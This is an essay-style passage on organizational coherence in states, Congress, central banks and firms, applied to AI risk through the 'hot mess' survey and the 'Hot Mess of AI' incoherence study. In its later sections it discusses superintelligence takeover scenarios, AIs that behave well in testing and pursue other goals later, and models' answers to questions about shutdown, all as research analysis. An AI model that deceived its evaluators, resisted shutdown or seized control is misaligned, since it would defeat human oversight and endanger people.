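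The test does not depend on results, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. Some of its conclusions are therefore surprising. New York Journal of Books' *How States Think* notes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 comes out as more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American Conservative's *Mearsheimer's Rationality* notes that Mearsheimer judges NATO's expansion to the east to have been rational although he is a famous critic of it, so he at least does not use "irrational" to mean "wrong".

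Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis passes the book's test, but his failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier does not. Many of the same people took part in both decisions, which suggests that the procedure made much of the difference.

The evidence for "most states, most of the time" is weaker. Mearsheimer and Rosato examine about a dozen well-known decisions. They chose many of them because other scholars had called them irrational, so they can argue that less disputed decisions would also count as rational. But famous decisions get unusual attention from leaders, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments deliberate about the thousands of smaller choices that also make up foreign policy.

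Deciding whether a discussion was open enough also takes judgment. Russia's decision to invade Ukraine is a hard case, because outsiders have no record of the discussions and Putin publicly humiliated his intelligence chief for a hesitant answer three days before the invasion.

A state whose every decision passed Mearsheimer and Rosato's test of rationality might still not be coherent. They count as credible both realist theories, which hold that states must compete for power, and several liberal theories, which hold that trade and democracy can bring lasting peace. A government could expand an alliance this year based on a liberal theory and arm against its new trading partners next year based on a realist one. Each decision would be rational by their test, but the two might work against each other.

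### Congress as a "they"

A president or prime minister is usually in charge of foreign policy, but no one has that role in a legislature. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they," not an "it," and called legislative intent an oxymoron. Majorities can prefer law A to B, B to C, and C to A, so which law passes may depend on the order in which members vote on them. In a direct vote, the law that passed might have lost to another, so its passage doesn't show what "the majority" wanted.

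Members who vote for the same words can also mean different things by them. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote to ban "vehicles" from parks. Of those 60, 25 want to ban only cars, 20 want to ban cars and motorcycles, and 15 want to ban bicycles as well. When a motorcyclist challenges a fine, a court might ask what the legislature intended. Most of the bill's supporters, 35 of 60, wanted to ban motorcycles, but they were a minority of the legislature. The court can't determine from the members' opinions alone whether to count only the supporters or the whole legislature.

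Many lawyers accept some version of this argument. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, shows that rival schools of legal interpretation share the premise that Congress has no intention about the difficult questions that reach the courts, but disagree about how judges should then decide them.

Others think Shepsle's reasoning would also deny that companies have intentions, since a company's board also consists of several people with different opinions. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction, but for a different reason, that Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation. A board can appoint an executive to settle what a vague resolution means, and her answer then counts as the company's. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects the skepticism about legislative intent. It argues that groups like Congress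 do act and make decisions, and that a court can find the meaning of a decision in the rules and context in which Congress made it, without imagining a collective mind.

That reply works best when the legislative record is clear. If the legislature had voted down an amendment to exempt motorcycles, a court would have good reason to uphold the fine. But one law with a clear meaning doesn't make Congress a coherent agent. Congress could ban motorcycles from parks in March and pay for motorcycle trails through them in June, and no one there is responsible for catching the contradiction.

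### How a state binds its later self

A government can also contradict itself without any disagreement. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning government that chooses the best policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defenses there, but once people have built houses, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result was surprising because the problem arises even when all households have identical tastes. By contrast, the partners who planned to wait for a larger payment were inconsistent only because one was more patient than the other.

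The most influential example concerns inflation. Surprise inflation can reduce unemployment for a while, because wages that workers agreed to earlier become cheaper for employers. Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment* expresses this as

u = uₙ − α(π − πₑ),

where u is unemployment, uₙ is its natural rate, π is inflation, πₑ is the inflation people expected, and α measures how strongly unemployment responds to a surprise.

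Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, α is 0.5, and the government wants to minimize u + π²/16, so that inflation does more harm the higher it gets. The table shows this total for two policies.

| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 5 | 4 |
| People expect 4% | 7 | 6 |

A government promises zero inflation. Its loss is the unemployment rate, plus 1 if inflation is 4 percent. If people believe the promise and sign wage contracts based on it, the government can reduce its loss from 5 to 4 by breaking the promise, because 4 percent inflation would lower unemployment from 5 to 3 percent. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect 4 percent inflation. The government is then better off delivering it, for a loss of 6, than causing a recession, for a loss of 7. A binding promise would have given it the same 5 percent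 unemployment without the inflation, for a loss of 5.

Thinking more carefully doesn't prevent this kind of time inconsistency, because each choice is already the best one available when the government makes it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* notes that similar problems arise in taxation and bank regulation, and that a government can improve outcomes by limiting its own discretion.

A government can do this by handing the decision to someone else. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who thought inflation twice as harmful as the public does would choose 2 percent inflation instead of 4, and the harm to the public would fall from 6 to 5.25. The banker must also be hard to dismiss, or the government could replace her as soon as it wanted surprise inflation.

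### Do independent central banks work?

Many countries made their central banks more independent in the 1990s, partly because of such arguments. The best-known evidence came from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

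The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation comes from a few countries, and something else may explain it. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that both reflect a powerful financial industry that opposes inflation. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have voted out any government that let prices soar. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron controlled for other differences between countries in 1997, they found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation.

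In May 1997 the British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Soon afterwards, the future inflation implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point, which suggests that investors found the government's promise to keep inflation low more credible. Because the change was a surprise, this is better evidence than a comparison of countries, but it only concerns expectations. Actual inflation was falling in many rich countries at the time, whatever their central bank laws. In New Zealand, inflation had already dropped a long way before a 1989 law made the central bank independent.

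It is also unclear how often governments face the temptation that the theory describes. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that his colleagues did not try to push unemployment below its natural rate. A central bank does not need a conservative banker to behave this way if its officials understand that trying to would raise inflation without lowering unemployment for long.

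In 1995, the economist Bennett McCallum made the more basic objection that delegation only moves the problem. A government that can't keep a promise about inflation might not keep a promise to leave its central bank alone. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, the last in March 2021, and the bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising quickly. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

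Delegation still helps if breaking the second promise is slower or more visible than breaking the first. A finance minister who sets interest rates can easily lower them before an election. If an independent bank sets them, she may have to change a law or publicly dismiss someone to do the same, and lenders may react before she gains anything. The state keeps to its plan because its later leaders find it difficult to change course, even if they want to.

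### Decisions by coincidence

A central bank has one narrow task and a target that everyone can check. Universities and many public agencies have neither, and their decisions may not follow from any goal. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) called such bodies "organized anarchies". Their goals are unclear, their members don't fully understand their own methods, and people come and go. A meeting to appoint a lecturer might turn into an argument about parking or the curriculum, depending on who attends and what concerns them. Cohen and his colleagues compared each occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand.

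They simulated the idea on a computer, with 10 participants, 10 decisions and 20 problems over 20 periods. The decisions and problems arrive gradually during the first half. In each period, every participant and every unsolved problem attaches to the open decision that seems closest to completion among those they have access to. Participants contribute energy to the decision they are attending, and the group makes that decision once the energy spent on it at least equals the energy its attached problems require.

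Suppose a decision about appointing a lecturer has two problems attached, which together need 4.4 units of energy to solve, and the participants supply 0.9 usable units per period. If both problems stay attached, the participants make the decision in the fifth period and solve them both. But if a decision about a new building looks closer to completion after three periods, both problems move to that decision. The participants then decide on the lecturer at once, without solving either problem. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" calls this "flight". In "oversight", a group makes a decision quickly, before any problem has attached to it.

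Cohen and colleagues varied the simulation's workload, its distribution of energy, and its rules about who could take part in which decisions. Decisions were made by flight or oversight more often than by solving problems, except when the workload was light. Problems and participants tended to move together from one decision to the next, so people kept meeting the same problems in new settings. Important problems were more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, but important decisions were less likely than minor ones to solve problems.

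These results come from assumptions, not from observing a university, so they show only that timing could produce such behavior. In 2001 Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts pointed out that the program did not match the theory. The theory treats solutions as independent of problems, but in the program they appear only as a number that scales the participants' energy. The participants also tend to move in packs rather than anarchically, because they all use the same rule to choose where to go.

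Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt the simulation so that each participant, problem and solution is a separate agent. Some of the original results depended on how the program was written, but the main ones held up. Most decisions still solved no problem, and the few problems that were solved were mostly at the lower levels of the hierarchy. A related version in an online library of models, *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, also lets members pass difficult problems to colleagues. In that version, postponing decisions and passing on problems did not necessarily harm the organization.

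If a real agency worked like this, the same request might succeed in a quiet month and fail in a busy one, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Researchers could test this by checking a planning committee's minutes to see whether similar applications fared differently depending on what else was on the agenda. This test would be more convincing than another simulation. It would also distinguish timing from politics, because a faction that controlled the committee should win in busy months too.

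### Talk for some, action for others

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson thought that inconsistency is often useful, whereas the garbage can model treats it as an accident. Public bodies need money, votes or permission from people who demand incompatible things. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), Brunsson argued that organizations reflect these conflicting demands to win support. They set up departments with opposing purposes, hold long discussions of problems they can't solve, and say one thing, decide another and do a third. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), which draws on ten years of studies and interviews, he argued that conflict between what an organization says and does can help it survive.

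Suppose some of a city's voters want cleaner air and others want shorter drives to work. Building a new road would anger the first group, and cancelling it would anger the second. So the city council adopts an ambitious climate plan and also builds the road, which gives each group something and preserves the council's majority. On Brunsson's account, the plan may even make the road possible, because it quiets the people who would otherwise have stopped it.

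This council's words contradict its actions, but its actions may still be consistent with each other. If it builds roads year after year and uses climate plans to keep its critics calm, its conduct fits one stable set of goals quite well, and an observer who ignored the speeches could predict it. Its actions would conflict with each other only if it built a road one year and tore it up the next, like the firm that obeyed whoever complained last.

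The claim about survival is plausible but hard to establish. Brunsson studied organizations that existed, so he could not easily see whether others had failed because people stopped trusting them. *Talk-Action Dynamics* starts from the opposite expectation, that people trust an organization when it lives up to its words, and that organizations need this trust to keep their legitimacy. Talk can also commit the speaker. Once the council has published a target for clean air, critics can hold it to that target, and a later council may find it easier to meet the target than to explain why it hasn't.

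A fair test would compare public bodies that face equally conflicting demands, and ask whether those with a wider gap between words and deeds keep their budgets and powers for longer. The answer probably depends on whether a body needs people to believe what it says. A council can build its road whether or not anyone believes its climate plan. The same hypocrisy would be ruinous for a central bank, which needs people to believe its promise of low inflation before they sign their wage contracts.

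## Do organizations become more coherent as they become more capable?

The evidence on firms and governments is mixed. Larger electricity companies in Texas bid closer to the most profitable level than smaller ones, but Congress is far more powerful than a village council and probably contradicts itself more often.

The question also matters in debates about AI. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal. In a well-known thought experiment, a company tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows human governments so that it can cover the Earth with paperclip factories. The system would have to be extremely capable and also stick to one goal through a long and difficult plan. People rarely stay that consistent, and many organizations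 don't either. If coherence tends to fall as capability rises, this kind of catastrophe is less likely.

### Sixty entities in order

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be. He observed that many people who worry about superintelligence assume it would also be "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent than any person or institution.

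Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of 14 people. Four people listed 60 entities between them, each covering one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as corporations, governments and non-profits. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein told them to judge capability and ignore how effectively an entity used it. Six others ranked the entities by coherence, considering how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess". He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them.

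The organizations that the first group judged smarter tended to be the ones the second group judged less coherent. The same was true of living creatures and AI models.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Although the overall pattern was larger than the margin of error, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence rankings measure. He called the survey a pilot. The raters were all scientists he knew, mostly with a background in neuroscience or machine learning, so they had no special knowledge of how a ministry or a charity works.

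The list may also have created the pattern among organizations. People asked to name institutions think of notable ones, and an institution can become notable either by being very capable or by pursuing one purpose with unusual consistency. Suppose capability and coherence are unrelated, so that of 100 organizations, 25 have both, 25 are only capable, 25 are only coherent, and 25 are neither. If nobody names the last 25, half of the capable organizations on the list are coherent, but all of the less capable ones are. Raters who judged every organization perfectly would still find the more capable ones less coherent on average.

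### Google with ten employees

The survey compared different organizations at one moment, so it can't show what happens to a single organization as it grows. A commenter on RobertM's 2026 forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, thought that Google is more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. This is only an impression, but it is easy to believe. Ten people in one office would almost certainly notice if they were building the same tool twice, whereas a company with many thousands of employees can do so for years without noticing.

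The same commenter suggested separating relative coherence from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an entity's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. As Google grew, its relative coherence probably fell, but its absolute coherence rose, because ten people could not have run a search engine, a map of the world and a phone operating system at the same time.

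Another commenter pointed out that Sohl-Dickstein's instructions combined different questions. One is whether a single utility function explains an entity's behavior, which favors entities with simple goals and makes a thermostat seem more coherent than Google. Another is whether an entity undermines itself. A teaching hospital treats patients, trains doctors and runs clinical trials, and no simple goal explains all three, but the work of each department may help the others. A small clinic with one goal can still undermine itself if its two doctors keep changing each other's prescriptions.

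Complicated plans can also look incoherent to people who don't understand them. Sohl-Dickstein raised this objection himself, suggesting that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. An insurer that raises prices in one county and gives money to the fire brigade in another may look erratic to an outsider, even if both decisions follow from the same wildfire forecast.

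He also suggested that organizations' internal rules for making decisions might let them direct many people toward a more coherent goal than those people could achieve alone. The survey can't confirm this, because rankings across such different categories are hard to interpret. At least one rater placed every organization above every individual in intelligence because organizations are made of people. But the suggestion fits other evidence, such as the way sentencing guidelines made federal judges' sentences more alike. It could also be true even if organizations become less coherent as they grow. A company of 10,000 could be more coherent than most of its employees and still less coherent than it was when it had ten.

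A better study would follow the same organizations for years and measure something more objective. Sohl-Dickstein proposed estimating the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to activities not directly linked to its mission. Researchers would still have to decide which activities those are. If a charity spends a third of its staff time raising money, that work might distract it from its mission, or the charity might be unable to pursue the mission without it.

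### Capability times coherence

An organization that becomes less coherent as it grows may still become better at getting what it wants. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. Suppose a small firm has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while a large firm has a capability of 100 and applies 50% of it coherently. The small firm's effectiveness is 9 and the large firm's is 50. The large firm would have to apply less than 9% of its capability coherently before the small firm became more effective.

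The survey can't show whether real organizations lose coherence that quickly. Rankings only order the entities, so a drop of ten places might mean a fall in coherence from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.9 to 0.1. We would also need to know how effectively each entity used its intelligence, which the raters were told to ignore.

The formula treats the incoherent part of an organization as idle. Two teams that unknowingly build the same tool fit this description, because one team's work is wasted but does no harm. It doesn't fit a firm that hires workers after one complaint and fires them after the next. If the incoherent part actively undoes the work of the coherent part, a firm with capability C and coherent fraction k has an effectiveness of

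C × k − C × (1 − k) = C × (2k − 1).

| | Capability | Coherent fraction | Effectiveness if the rest is idle | Effectiveness if the rest undoes the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| Large firm | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 20 |
| Large, less coherent firm | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

If the parts of a large firm work against each other, a small loss of coherence can cancel the whole advantage of size. Most firms probably fall between the two columns, since a firm that mostly undid its own work would not last long in a competitive market.

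An organization's effectiveness at reaching its own goals is also different from its influence on everyone else. If one department of a company drains a marsh and another floods it again, the company has achieved nothing, but the wildlife may be dead. Critics of the survey therefore argue that its result is weak evidence about danger. The commenter who used the Google example imagined a young orca civilization, which would have much less to fear from a nematode worm than from humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

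### Measuring incoherence in AI models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement, though only for AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the research came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave a model the same question many times and examined whether it made the same mistake each time or a different one. They split the error into two parts:

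error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent direction. Of the kinds of coherence that apply to an organization, low error-incoherence is closest to the absence of noise.

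For example, an insurer repeatedly asks a model to estimate the cost of a roof repair that will cost $10,000. The answers average $9,000 and typically differ from that average by $2,000. The squared bias is 1,000² = 1 million and the variance is 2,000² = 4 million. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total, which is 80 percent.

Hägele and colleagues used this method, with a version of the formula suited to probabilities where necessary, on several kinds of task:

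- multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge
- real software problems, which a model had to fix well enough to pass a set of automatic tests
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being shut down

The researchers tested leading models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family) and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On one question about being disconnected, which they picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

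Their clearest result is that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so this might only mean that models guess more on hard questions, as some readers objected. The researchers therefore also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the incoherence. A model that is already unsure may think for longer and settle on a less predictable answer.

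The results for size are mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were equally or slightly more incoherent. In another experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models ended up closer to that point, but size reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

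The researchers reduced incoherence by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaging them in groups of up to 32. As with the adjusters' estimates, this reduced variance but left bias unchanged. In the roof example, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 1 million and error-incoherence to 50 percent. Averaging works for estimates, including opinions about whether to knock down a wall, but it is often impractical for actions such as the demolition itself, which an insurer can't repeat.

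In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They also concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals. A model that learns from a bad measure of success may fail the same way every time, as Wells Fargo's branch staff did.

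### Incoherent but almost never wrong

The study's measure describes what kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many. RobertM described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its total error is only about 0.001, but nearly all of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is above 99.9999 percent. RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that such a model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

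Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but replied that the nearly perfect one would still leave us much better off, because when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies and from one moment to the next. This is a reasonable answer if we only care about what happens when a model fails. But he also agreed that the measure does not cover how consistent a model is when it succeeds, and the paperclip system is frightening mainly because it succeeds at almost everything it tries.

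The formula for software tasks makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any slip ruins it. A model that slips on 1 percent of steps finishes the task 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the time. A model that slips on 0.1 percent of steps finishes it 90 percent of the time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a model that succeeds with probability p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence is

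p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

For a single pass-or-fail test, then, the measure equals the success rate. The steadier model scores 90 percent for incoherence and the clumsier one 37 percent, even though the steadier model is much better at carrying out a long plan. Across many tests, the measure is an average of the success rates, weighted toward tests the model often fails, so it doesn't necessarily rise as a model improves. This arithmetic doesn't by itself explain why errors were more incoherent on longer tasks, since models generally did worse on those tasks.

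Bias is also weak evidence of a wrong goal. RobertM noted that the small models in the optimizer experiment failed because they could not follow the right path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Similarly, adjusters with an outdated price list underestimate the cost of every repair even if they want to get it right.

Variation can even be the best strategy, as another commenter pointed out. In the game where the United States inspects Cuba half the time, the strategy contains no mistake, but a researcher who assumed that "inspect" was always the right answer would count half of the apparent error as variance. The study mostly avoided this problem by using questions with one right answer, but many decisions in business and war don't have one.

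RobertM also thought the study largely assumed away deception, in which an AI behaves well during testing and pursues a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. That is true if researchers measure the outcome the AI is working toward. If they measure only its answers during testing, it may make a few random mistakes and look both friendly and incoherent.

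They also read the results on size differently. RobertM observed that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the study's three main comparisons showed a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. But those two were his 2023 survey, which the study reprinted, and the optimizer experiment. The third, which used ordinary language models, gave mixed results. The revised blog post fairly calls the relationship "inconsistent".

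The criticism also led to a narrower term in the paper, "error-incoherence". One author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the study had not examined other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the blog post. A commenter who defended the study still called it extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

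Some of the incoherence may also be fixable. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that models often fail on long tasks because they lose track of something they read near the beginning. Researchers could test this by repeating the information just before the model decides, much as an office puts the file back on an official's desk before a hearing. The post reports no results.

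### Does incoherence make a powerful system safe?

The survey and the study do support a modest conclusion, that we can't assume a system will become single-minded just because it becomes more capable. Anyone who predicts that an AI will pursue one goal for years needs a further reason. Commercial pressure may be one. Customers want AI models that can finish long tasks, and a commenter on RobertM's post noted how eager the industry is to do well on a benchmark from the research organization METR that measures how long a task models can complete. Sohl-Dickstein replied to a similar point that companies work to reduce total errors, not the share that comes from variance. But a model that makes few errors can carry out a long plan, whatever share of them comes from variance.

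A powerful but incoherent system may still be dangerous. The large firm in the first example wasted half of its capability and was still more than five times as effective as the small one. Incoherence can also go unnoticed. Sohl-Dickstein argued that it is less likely to come as a surprise than a hidden goal, because it would be obvious at every stage of development, but Wells Fargo's directors did not know for years how widespread the fake accounts were.

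Incoherence protects against some kinds of harm more than others. Overthrowing a government takes many steps that have to fit together, so an organization that often makes random mistakes is much less likely to succeed. Other harms take only one step. A single department of a chemical company can poison a river even if the company's departments can't agree on a strategy.

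## Are corporations superintelligences?

Large corporations are powerful even when their departments disagree, and some writers think they already are what people fear AI will become. A corporation can do things no person can, and it pursues profit, sometimes doing great harm in the process. If that makes it a superintelligence, we have centuries of experience with superintelligences. But people who make this comparison draw conflicting conclusions from it.

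### Three conclusions from one comparison

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) concluded that corporations are the real danger. He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI assigned to pick strawberries that covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a system could solve problems no human could without considering whether its plan was a good idea. He then decided that technology companies already behave this way. The people in charge can presumably reflect on what they are doing, but the market doesn't reward them for it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

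Later that month, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, called corporations "slow AI" in *Dude, you broke the Future!* and used their history to predict where technology would lead. The political theorist David Runciman extended the comparison to states in *The Handover* (2023). He describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to act for them, and that are more powerful and live longer than any person. He thinks our experience with them can teach us about AI, but he also worries about what states and corporations will do with AI.

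Other people find the history of corporations reassuring. Companies have helped make much of the world richer, and laws, rivals and customers have mostly kept them under control. Katja Grace and Nathan Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) includes the objection that people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are, and might handle AI the same way, by keeping track of which systems deserve trust and making them compete for users.

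Grace had earlier used corporations to test the usual argument for fearing AI, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The argument is that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that these goals will probably conflict with ours, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Grace replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and found that the argument still seemed to work. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity, so the argument appears to prove too much. She anticipated the replies that the humans who make up corporations can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to pose such a threat. But if those differences keep us safe from corporations, the argument about AI has to include them.

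### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that vastly outperforms any existing one across many general fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter.

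AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, concludes that corporations are closer to collective superintelligence than to the other kinds, although Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than today's organizations. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because this work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

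Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, also compared companies with individuals task by task. Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than find its strongest player. Adding a thousand weaker players would hardly have helped, and the company would still have lost to the world champion.

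In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to discuss and vote on each move. Several strong young players recommended moves to them. The crowd played much better than most of its members could have, but Kasparov won in 62 moves.

Numbers help less when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose one actuary would need 100 days to develop a new kind of insurance policy, and 20 of those days consist of steps that she can't divide or do out of order. If the rest divides perfectly among n people, the project takes

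20 + 80/n days.

If a job takes one actuary 100 days, and 20 of those days are work that can't be shared, ten people finish in 28 days and a thousand still need slightly more than 20. A machine that worked 50 times as fast as the actuary would finish alone in two days. A large insurer can settle thousands of claims a day, but each claim may still take weeks. This slowness gives courts and regulators time to respond to what a corporation does.

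Some work needs so many people that a single mind can't compete, however clever it is. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. One AI system somewhat smarter than a person would therefore be much less capable than a large corporation at such projects. To match the corporation, it would have to be far faster or smarter, or a great many such systems would have to work together.

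### Finding good ideas and recognizing them

A corporation can also ask many people for ideas and use the best one. Suppose that the quality of proposals for a new strategy follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what happens as more people each contribute one proposal. In the last column, the board can only estimate each proposal's quality, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10.

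| Number of proposals | Average quality of the best one | Average quality of the one the board picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 61 |
| 100 | 75 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 73 |

Returns diminish quickly whether or not the board judges perfectly, since the first ten people add almost as much as the next 990. A board with fallible judgment does worse with 1,000 proposals than a board with perfect judgment does with 100. The calculation also overstates how well the corporation does, because it assumes people think independently, which colleagues rarely do.

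An exceptionally good idea may be the hardest to recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A committee of professional players would probably have rejected the move.

Corporations are often worse at strategy than their best employees, partly because an employee with a good plan has to convince other people, some of whom understand the problem less well or would lose their jobs if the company adopted it. Companies in the Texas electricity market were superhuman at generating electricity but not at selling it, since one analyst with a simple bidding rule could have earned nearly every company more than its own bids did.

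### Do a company's computers count?

These comparisons count only a corporation's people. A forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argues that they should count its computers too. The post responds to Luke Muehlhauser, then a prominent advocate of research on AI risk, who had said that organizations are less versatile than human beings and that the size of human skulls limits organizations' thinking. The post replies that an oil company doesn't need to compose music to be intelligent, since only skills that serve its goals matter. Its thinking also takes place in warehouses of computers, and it can raise money to buy more or to fund AI research. The post concludes that many organizations are already smarter than people and are making themselves smarter.

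Progress in AI has made this reply stronger. Yudkowsky's example of Go is out of date, because any company can now run a program that beats every human player, and it can also play superb chess at one second a move. Yudkowsky also argued that corporations show little interest in improving how they think. As evidence, he noted that very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. That may still be true of most corporations, but AI companies now use their models to write software and to help develop the next models.

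Yet the more a company relies on software to think, the less reassurance about AI we can draw from it. The comparison was meant to use what we know about large groups of people to predict how AI would behave. We have centuries of experience with companies made up of people, but very little with companies whose most capable members are AI systems. If such a company wins at Go, we learn about its software rather than about corporations in general.

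### Goals that no member holds

Corporations do resemble the systems that worry AI researchers in some important ways. One is that an organization can pursue a goal none of its members hold. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave an example in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), his reply to Chiang. Everyone who works at Facebook knows people value time with their friends offline. But the company has no incentive to use that knowledge, so it has little effect on what the company does.

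This example also answers Chiang's question about why a brilliant AI would keep planting strawberries. The system could understand that people would hate the result, just as Facebook's staff understand friendship, and still have no reason to stop. More intelligence would help it predict people's objections without making it care about them.

Corporations also pursue measurable substitutes for what their owners want, as Wells Fargo did when it rewarded branch staff for opening accounts. They are persistent as well, and a company whose original product becomes obsolete usually looks for another instead of closing.

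Corporations pursue profit much less single-mindedly than the strawberry AI pursues strawberries. Most American retail chains give up millions of dollars a year by charging nearly the same prices in all their stores. Corporations also leave many conflicts between their goals unresolved. They are therefore a poor model of a machine that would take apart the planet to raise its output by another 1 percent.

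### Who is responsible for the harm?

Pettit's co-author Christian List considers group agents a special case of AI. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that both can be agents, but that an ordinary AI system runs on electronic hardware, while a group agent runs on people and the rules that connect them.

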